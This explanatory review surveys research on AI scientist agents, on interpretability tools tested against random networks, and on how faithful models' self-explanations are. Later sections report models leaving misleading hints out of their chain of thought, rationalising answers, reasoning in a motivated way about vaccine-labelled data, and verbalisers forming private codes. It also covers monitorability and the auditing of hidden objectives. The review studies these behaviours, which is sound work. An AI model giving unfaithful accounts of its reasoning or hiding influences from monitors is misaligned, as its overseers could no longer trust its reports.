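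*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) states the general rule that evidence should overturn a familiar explanation only when the likelihood ratio in favour of the alternative is greater than the prior odds against it. This follows from Bayes's theorem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one file in 1,000 has a corrupted column and that the textbook account of rhodopsin has a one in ten million chance of being wrong. The prior odds are then 10,000 to 1 in favour of a corrupted column. Even if the observed pattern is ten times as probable under the new biology as under corruption, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 in favour of corruption.

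Zhang and Li reply that the agents apply this scepticism only to evidence that contradicts the expected answer, and that in most runs that kept the old answer, the agent never mentioned a conflict. The second point is stronger, because any use of prior knowledge is selective in this way. They add that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

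That figure depends heavily on two of the seven questions about cell numbers, and Zhang and Li say both allow a second defensible analysis. On the other five, the agents followed the reversal in every run for four and in no run for the fifth, an average of 80%. On the 11 questions about genes, the average was 58%. So the agents seem to resist implausible data more than ordinary data, although five questions are too few to establish this. Hiding the gene names doesn't show whether the resistance was unreasonable, because it also hides what made the data implausible.

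The wording of some questions also encourages agents to answer from memory. The tendon question is which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and editing the file doesn't change which marker the original researchers used. The example prompt published with BAISBench tells agents that some answers may need extra knowledge.

Always following the data would be a bad policy, because the data may be wrong. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, left the source tables intact but corrupted what an agent's tools returned, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. Agents built on a GPT model completed 92% to 99% of the tasks with correct output and 59% to 67% with corrupted output. An agent that accepted whatever its tools returned would do badly on these corrupted tasks, even though it would do well on Zhang and Li's reversals. Tao and Yin's agents could have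 checked the source tables, whereas Sonnet had no second source for RHO. *ClashEval* (2024) found that older models abandoned correct knowledge for false retrieved text more than 60% of the time, but less often when the text was unrealistic.

Prior knowledge does more harm when a familiar explanation is only slightly wrong. Chauhan gave Claude Code simulated measurements from worlds with altered physical laws, including one where drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of in direct proportion. In one run, the agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but reported the familiar proportional law because it was simpler. All five runs on altered drag produced laws that passed a test on new data, but only one recovered the true law. Only 22 of the 60 planned trials had results, and just two of those used the familiar laws, so the study cannot show that familiarity caused the mistakes.

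In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) reversed Zhang and Li's approach by keeping the numbers the same and changing their labels. Four agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer, and the records contained a real harmful effect. GLM-5.2 found the effect in 100% of runs when the exposure was labelled alcohol and in 12% when it was labelled COVID-19 vaccination. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict did not depend on the label in this task.

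Different prior beliefs could justify different conclusions from the same numbers, but not changing the analysis to suit the result. In these records, adjusting for clinic visits and medication that came after the exposure is a mistake that makes the harm look smaller. Opus preferred this adjustment in 66% of the vaccine runs and 6% of the alcohol runs. An agent might think the adjustment suits vaccines better, so Yang built a second dataset with no real effect, in which the same mistake makes the exposure look harmful. Gemini and GLM, which had also preferred the adjustment more often for vaccines, now preferred it only for alcohol, in 12% and 20% of runs respectively. Opus no longer preferred it for either exposure. Yang calls this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, the selective use of evidence to protect a belief.

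More precise instructions reduced the problem. Specifying in the prompt that the question was about the total effect of the exposure raised GLM's rate of finding the harm from vaccination from 12% to 28%. Also labelling the later visits and medication as measured after the exposure raised it to 46%, still less than half the rate for alcohol.

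## Interpretability methods applied to random networks

Editing the data can reveal that an agent's conclusion did not come from the data. Interpretability researchers can similarly test a method by replacing the trained network with one that has random weights. If the method produces equally convincing explanations of both networks, those explanations are not evidence of what the trained network learned.

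A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of calculations. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the numbers that control these calculations. The intermediate results are called activations. Anyone with access to the network can read its weights and activations, and interpretability research tries to find out what they mean. Some researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to a concept. Others look for circuits, which are parts of the network that can perform a particular task on their own. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, tries to recover the algorithm that the network runs and locate it within the network.

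### The dead salmon

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with brain scans. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported a scan of a dead fish. As Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009) recounts, the researchers showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. The scanner divides space into small cubes called voxels, and the usual analysis tests each voxel for a response. A typical scan has about 130,000 of them. Even with a strict significance threshold of 0.001, an average of

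130,000 × 0.001 = 130

would appear to respond by chance. Some of the salmon's voxels did appear to respond, but no clusters remained once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. *Go Figure*, a paper about images in neuroscience, complains that people often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, when its message was only that researchers should make this correction. The study's single figure may have caused some of the confusion, because it showed the results before the correction but not after it.

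In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) used a version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with random weights that had not been trained on any language. They had it process 300 sentences from film reviews. Its activations still had statistically significant links to whether the sentences were positive or negative.

A multiple-testing correction removes only some links of this kind. The standard version of BERT has 768 activations per word at each layer, so testing each one separately at the 5% level would flag about 38 by chance. A correction removes these, as it did with the salmon.

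Other links between activations and labels remain after any statistical correction because they are not due to chance. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so a sentence containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "wonderful". Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the activations, and a probe can learn which patterns go with positive reviews. The link will hold for new sentences, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

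### Features in untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular interpretability tools, have the same weakness. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds another network's activations from a large set of features, using only a few at a time, in the hope that each feature will match one concept. There are usually tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model label each one (discussed in the next section). They then score each label by how well a model can use it to pick out the words that activate the feature.

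Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. One feature in an untrained network responded to the word "papers" and had a sensible label about written documents. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, so that the input had no consistent meaning. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models, so the problem seems to get worse with size.

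Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights preserve much of the structure of the text. Suppose that a word's input vector x is a mixture of a few underlying features, x = Dz. Here z lists how strongly each feature is present, with zeros for most of them, and D gives each feature a direction. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed but the mixture z has not, so an autoencoder can recover the features just as well. Real networks also contain non-linear steps, but in toy examples these seemed to preserve the structure and perhaps sharpen it.

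Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. This measure distinguished trained networks from random ones, which the average label score did not. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if a network builds up abstract concepts, while in random networks most features responded to only one or a few words in every layer.

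*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. This made little difference to the usual measures of quality.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations it reproduces | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
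| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the network's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are less damning than they look, because the strongest of the partly random versions could still learn a good deal. Each feature started with a random direction and could move away from it as long as the cosine between the old and new directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular) stayed at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the new direction could have a cosine of up to 0.6 with any useful direction perpendicular to the old one. By comparison, two random directions among the 2,304 dimensions of the main model's activations at that layer typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304 ≈ 0.02.

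A second experiment is harder to dismiss because the researchers knew which features the autoencoders should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore describe activations well using mostly features that didn't produce them.

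### An algorithm that fits any network

Probes and autoencoders only describe activations. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the activations and observing the effect, which is the idea behind causal abstraction. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a map that links each of its variables to part of the network's activations. If the network runs the algorithm, changing the linked activations should have the same effect on the output as changing the variable. To test this, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the linked activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of tests in which the outputs match is called interchange intervention accuracy.

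*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) showed that a perfect score can be worthless as evidence if the map between the proposed algorithm and the network's activations may be arbitrarily complex. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", which the network should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues trained a neural network with up to eight layers to map this variable to the activations of Pythia models. The map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

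This is possible because a random network's activations still contain the names. The map can learn to read the sentence from the activations, then change the activations to produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues also proved that a perfect map exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that no layer loses information about the input and that every layer can be set to produce any output. Without limits on the map, the claim that a network runs a certain algorithm is therefore close to unfalsifiable.

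A map can also overfit. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

Most researchers limit the map to linear functions, which makes a claim about the algorithm easier to refute. On the task with the two names, linear maps became accurate only as the network learned the task. But this limit assumes that networks store information linearly, which other studies suggest is not always true. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

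### Comparing a score with many random networks

A probe or a map can thus score well on a network that has learned nothing, so the score needs something to compare it with. Méloux and colleagues propose a general test for this in their paper on dead salmons. The researcher creates B random versions of the network, applies the same interpretability method to each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1).

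Suppose a sentiment probe is right 78% of the time on the trained network, and 3 of 99 random networks do at least as well. Then

p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04.

The formula adds 1 to count the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top four 4% of the time.

Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each.

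| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with a simple guess | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Every layer does better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia, 160 million weights | Every layer does much better | The final layers are significantly better |

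Despite the result in the first row, BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more than the original 1,000 sentences might have confirmed that advantage. But anyone who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited training with a result that random weights nearly matched.

A network that has learned nothing can still pass a comparison with random networks by chance, especially when all 12 of BERT's layers are tested. Méloux and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the protection when they say that no dead-salmon artefacts can remain if the random networks have entirely new weights. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/12 ≈ 0.004, but with 100 random networks the p-value cannot be below 1/101 ≈ 0.01. A researcher would need at least 239 random networks, or could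 compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random one.

Some methods distinguish trained networks from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a way to find features in individual activations. On a scale where chance is 0.5, the method's average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 on three trained language models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them. It found none of the 175 features in two of the random models and 11 in the third. Each model had only one random version, so the formula above could not give a p-value below 0.5 for any of them, but the gap between trained and random versions was wide in all three.

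### What to randomise

The test result depends on which part of the network or the data the researcher randomises, because each choice checks something different.

| What the researcher randomises | What a better score on the original shows |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Training added something somewhere in the network |
| All the weights except the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input | The later layers added something |
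| The labels | The activations contain information about the label, as a random network's often do |
| The directions of the activations, by a random rotation | The concept lines up with individual activations and not only with combinations of them |

The place-name experiment kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. This fell to about 38% after the embeddings passed through the random layers, and the trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones. Randomising the embeddings too would probably have made the trained network look much more impressive by comparison.

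The scale of the random weights also matters. In most of their random networks, Heap and colleagues gave each weight matrix the same mean and variance as its trained counterpart. These networks resembled the trained models more closely than the models' actual starting weights did. Random weights on the wrong scale can therefore make the comparison too easy to pass.

Shuffling labels can also be too easy a test. *PhysSAE* (2026) covers networks that solve physics equations, where the concepts are quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a concept's values destroys this smoothness, and every concept in the study passed the test by a wide margin. *PhysSAE* therefore compared each network with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations.

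When a claim is about the content of a network's training, the right comparison is a network trained on different content. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses language models to predict human brain responses. It compares trained models with randomly weighted ones to measure how much training improves the predictions, and models trained on simple stories with models trained on computer code to test whether the training content matters.

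### Many explanations for one network

If an explanation fits a trained network better than it fits random networks, then training made a difference. The explanation may still be incorrect, because other admissible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. In that case, statisticians would say that the explanation is not identifiable from the available observations.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) had already examined this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Three of its four authors also worked on the dead-salmon paper. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as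 a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places where the network might run them. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 places altogether, and every fit had an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings was 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but never to one. The team also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The complete network must have at least as many, since each can be combined with the unchanged earlier layers.

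These counts overstate the disagreement between explanations. Adding a connection that makes no difference to a working circuit produces another working circuit, so six such connections turn one circuit into 2⁶ = 64. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove these duplicates, but in these experiments it still left more than one explanation. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but argue that someone would have to show why it disappears.

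Several explanations can fit for two main reasons. The first is underspecification, in which the allowed explanations are so flexible that many match the evidence, as with Sutter's non-linear maps. The usual remedy is to allow fewer explanations. The second is that a network may contain redundant causal paths, each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

The dead-salmon paper gives a minimal example of redundant paths. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a binary input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that includes only one node treats the other as always 0.

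| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicted by "only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted by "only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted by "both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations fit the first two columns, which cover everything the network does in normal use, so more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. Choosing the simplest does not help either, because "only A" and "only B" are equally simple and both are wrong. Forcing each node to 1 in turn rules out every explanation except the correct one. But in a large network, redundant paths may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will reveal them. Until someone finds those interventions, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit rather than an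 arbitrary one.

They also argue that a lack of identifiability is the common cause of the field's false discoveries, which seems too broad. It explains the competing circuits, but the salmon's active voxels were ordinary chance findings. How well a probe can predict sentiment from a random network's activations has a single correct answer, and the mistake is to treat that answer as evidence of what the network learned.

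### Real structure and useful explanations

Researchers usually study a language model to find out what it has learned, and a feature that also appears with random weights is not evidence of that. Such a feature is not necessarily false, however. Unlike a dead salmon, which has no information about the people in a photograph, a random network carries information about its input. Heap and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder trained on a random network may faithfully describe the simple computation the network performs.

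Another reply is that an explanation need not be unique, or even true in every detail, if it helps people predict and control the network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but give identical predictions. When critics showed that interchange interventions could activate paths that are normally inactive, defenders of the method similarly answered that the resulting explanations could still be used to predict and control the network's behaviour.

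It is reasonable to judge explanations by their usefulness, but random baselines are still necessary. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random autoencoder matched the fully trained one at targeted edits, which are a test of control. This may be good news for someone who only wants to make such edits, because the partly random autoencoder needs less training. But it undermines the claim that successful edits prove that the features are the network's own.

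The comparison with physics also holds only for explanations that predict the same result for every intervention, and competing circuits often predict different results. In the example with two nodes, "only A matters" predicts the output perfectly as long as nobody interferes with the network. A developer who relied on that explanation to remove an unwanted behaviour would delete A, but B would keep the network behaving exactly as before.

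## Models' accounts of their own reasoning and of neurons

Circuits and algorithms are hard to read, so researchers often use plain-language explanations written by a language model. The model may explain its own answer, label a neuron in another network, or describe a network's activations at one point in a text. Its explanation can be clear even if the network did not compute anything like what it describes.

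### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A chain of thought is faithful if it describes the process that actually produced the answer. Researchers can rarely observe that process directly, but they can introduce a known cause and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues changed the models' answers and that the models never mentioned them.

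Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models in 2025. Its researchers added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The exact rates deserve little weight, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young suspects that the models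 suppress the acknowledgment, though it may be missing simply because final answers are shorter.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In another experiment that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests that use only misleading hints may therefore overstate how often models report what influenced them.

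Comparable figures for the newest commercial models are scarce. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests but use different methods, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically in its safety framework reports.

### Rationalisation without a planted hint

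Models also rationalise when nobody has planted a hint. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models to make the same comparison in both orders. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200.

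The team put 4,834 such pairs to 15 models, asking each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. Rates ranged from 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude's low rate is consistent with its poor result on hints, because the hint test covers only answers that a known cause had changed, whereas the model has no need to rationalise on most of these pairs. When the team allowed Claude to think for much longer, its rate rose slightly because it invented reasons for answers to some questions it had previously declined to answer.

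Arcuschin and colleagues accept that reversing a question might change which facts a model recalls, which could be mistaken for rationalisation. But they could partly predict the bias from the model's activations before it began reasoning, which is evidence against this explanation.

A model's account of its reasoning can also be false when its answer is right. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. Both methods give 95, so nobody could have detected the false account by checking the answer.

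### What reasoning text is still good for

A chain of thought that omits one influence may still reveal others. Young cites an argument by Bowen Baker and colleagues that monitoring only requires an account that varies with the behaviour the monitor is looking for, even if the account is incomplete. Such an account would be enough for many attempts to read an agent's motives from its reasoning. The text should also be more informative when a model cannot solve a problem without writing down intermediate results, because its later steps then have to use what it wrote.

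*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by deleting one sentence at a time, on film reviews and school mathematics problems. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer less than 18% of the time, and the paper calls their reasoning "decorative". Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, depended more on the sentences. However, a low figure does not prove that the reasoning is irrelevant. If either of two sentences is enough for the answer, deleting one changes nothing, just as disabling one of two redundant nodes leaves a network's output unchanged. Models also need little or no written reasoning to tell whether a film review is positive.

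The best evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who measured whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behaviour. They asked 18 models for decisions about, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and for an explanation of each decision. A second model then predicted what the first would decide about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

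gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20 = 25%. The explanations of all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions were wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle fitted the first decision, and only the second revealed that the model was not following it.

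Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had made the same decision. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to predict their own and each other's behaviour, and found no such advantage. Both results could be right, since the first concerns explanations by mostly larger models and the second concerns yes-or-no predictions after training.

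An explanation can also predict a model's behavior well without any self-observation. A model that gives a lot of weight to a patient's age will probably also mention age when asked for its reasons, because the same tendency affects both outputs. Likewise, the schoolbook account of addition would help someone predict Claude's sums whether or not Claude adds that way. Better predictions are therefore good evidence that an explanation is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes the computation.

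### A label that fits the best examples

Researchers also use language models to explain parts of other networks. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard procedure for neurons in 2023:

1. Show a language model passages in which the neuron was highly active, and ask it for a short label.
2. Give a model only the label and have it predict how active the neuron will be on each word of some text.
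3. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

The score depends heavily on the text used in the second step. In an invented example, a neuron responds only to the names of months, and the passages that activate it most are full of dates. A model labels the neuron "words about time".

| | 1,000 words from the top passages | 1,000 words of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
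| Words that activate the neuron | 20 | 5 |
| Words for which the label predicts activity | 25 | 40 |
| Correct predictions of activity | 20 | 5 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 0.35 |

The label correctly predicts activity on every month, but in ordinary text it also predicts activity on words such as "soon" and "clock", where the neuron is inactive. Testing the label on more months would not reveal this error. A tester needs to include words like these, as well as words for which the label predicts no activity.

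In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that the examples that most activate a neuron can mislead. For a neuron in BERT, these sentences suggested one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested neuron labels written by GPT-4 and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. They also intervened on the neurons and found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the labels implied. Even a label that passes the prediction test may describe something that a random network also does, so it also needs the random baselines described earlier.

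### Describing an activation in sentences

Newer methods do not need example passages, because they train a language model to read activations directly. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that receives some of that model's activations together with a question, and answers in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports tests in which an oracle had to reveal a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never state. However, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an evaluation on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

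An oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by training two models together. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small squared distance between h and the reconstruction. The usual measure of success is

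1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation),

which is 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect one. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

These descriptions contain many false details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a text stating that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the person's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly concerned somebody's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell and then Tracy Ellzell. Across the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. That range somewhat overstates the confabulation, because a true claim about what the model was thinking would also have no support in the text, but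 this does not explain the invented names.

Even so, the descriptions carry information about the source text beyond its topic. Lek and colleagues gave another model only a description and asked it questions about the source text. In their own reruns of the method, the model typically gave the right answer about three to eleven times as much probability with the correct description as with the description of a closely related text that had a different answer. If the descriptions captured only the topic, the two probabilities would have been the same.

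False details survive because the training rewards descriptions that identify an activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can do this without being true of the activation. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about describing people. Calling a party guest "the man drinking a martini" can pick out the right person even if his glass contains water.

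In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested this by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. For one released autoencoder, only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a noticeable difference when changed. The true share is probably higher, because when an activation was known to contain a topic, a similar check recovered it only 28% of the time. Adjusting for that rate would give roughly 7%, which is still low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to tell which individual claims were true. They advise readers to trust recurring themes more than details.

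Dingeto found a worse problem in small artificial tests, where the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. The verbaliser's false statements carried information that only the reconstructor trained with it could use. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of false statements that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions and translating them into French, and saw little loss. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but not against codes that rely on false statements, which keep their meaning when paraphrased or translated.

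More training does not necessarily make explanations more plausible. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which the plausibility of the explanations fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

### Reading the activation or guessing from the prompt

A verbaliser's description of a network's activations can be true and still reveal nothing about the network. If the activations preserve the prompt, the verbaliser can recover it and answer from its own general knowledge. To test for this, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared verbalisers with a model that saw the prompt but no activations, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama 3.1, a verbaliser trained to answer questions about activations was right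 64% of the time, and so was the prompt-only model. With Ministral, the verbaliser scored 61% and the prompt-only model 68%. A high score on these questions is therefore not evidence that the verbaliser learned what the network knows.

For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained the target network on biographies of invented people, which the verbaliser had not seen. When the favourite foods, sports and other attributes were also invented, the verbaliser never gave a correct answer. That test was almost impossible to pass, since the verbaliser would have had to name a food it had never encountered. A fairer version assigned ordinary foods and sports to the people at random, but the verbaliser still got no more than 8% right on any attribute. The researchers then taught the facts only to the verbaliser. It named the right food 45% of the time from the activations of a target network that had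 not been taught the facts.

More recent work shows that activations can help beyond what a model gets from reading the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a writer's native language or age group, or the period when a book was written. With almost all of the 32 question wordings, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Descriptions that only summarised the text would be unlikely to help this much. The practical advantage is limited, however, because Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone.

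Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can show why it made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If Qwen answered that question wrongly, they removed the mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge had to determine whether it had from a description of the activation at the mark. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor their improvements to the method raised the judge's score. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

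### Predicting what an edit will change

An explanation of a model's behaviour should imply which changes to the prompt would alter the behaviour and which would not. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test on this principle. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing a function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With the values 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the original names misled it.

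The researchers collected edits that changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and others that seemed promising but changed it by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated the probability that each edit would matter. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen effective edit gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen ineffective one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the predicting model could use | Score |
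|---|---|
| The transcript alone | 0.814 |
| The transcript and an activation oracle | 0.810 |
| The transcript and a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| The transcript and a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, nor did replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predicting model. The descriptions nearly always mentioned both the feature an edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. They could also suggest the wrong cause. In one conversation about the streaming site Twitch, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had not mentioned. It had copied a default value from the instructions for an unrelated tool, and it stopped naming "xqc" when the researchers changed that value. But the autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and since xQc is one, the predicting model concluded that Gemma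 had chosen a celebrity.

The results also show why a test needs edits that should have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective edits but fell from 73% to 63% on effective ones. The tool had mainly made the predicting model more inclined to answer "no effect", so a test using only one kind of edit would have made the tool look clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

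These tools have done better in audits of models that researchers had given a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted objective often appears in the activations as something foreign to the prompt, which makes it easier to spot than an ordinary cause already in the prompt. They also barred the predicting model from changing the prompt or the activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

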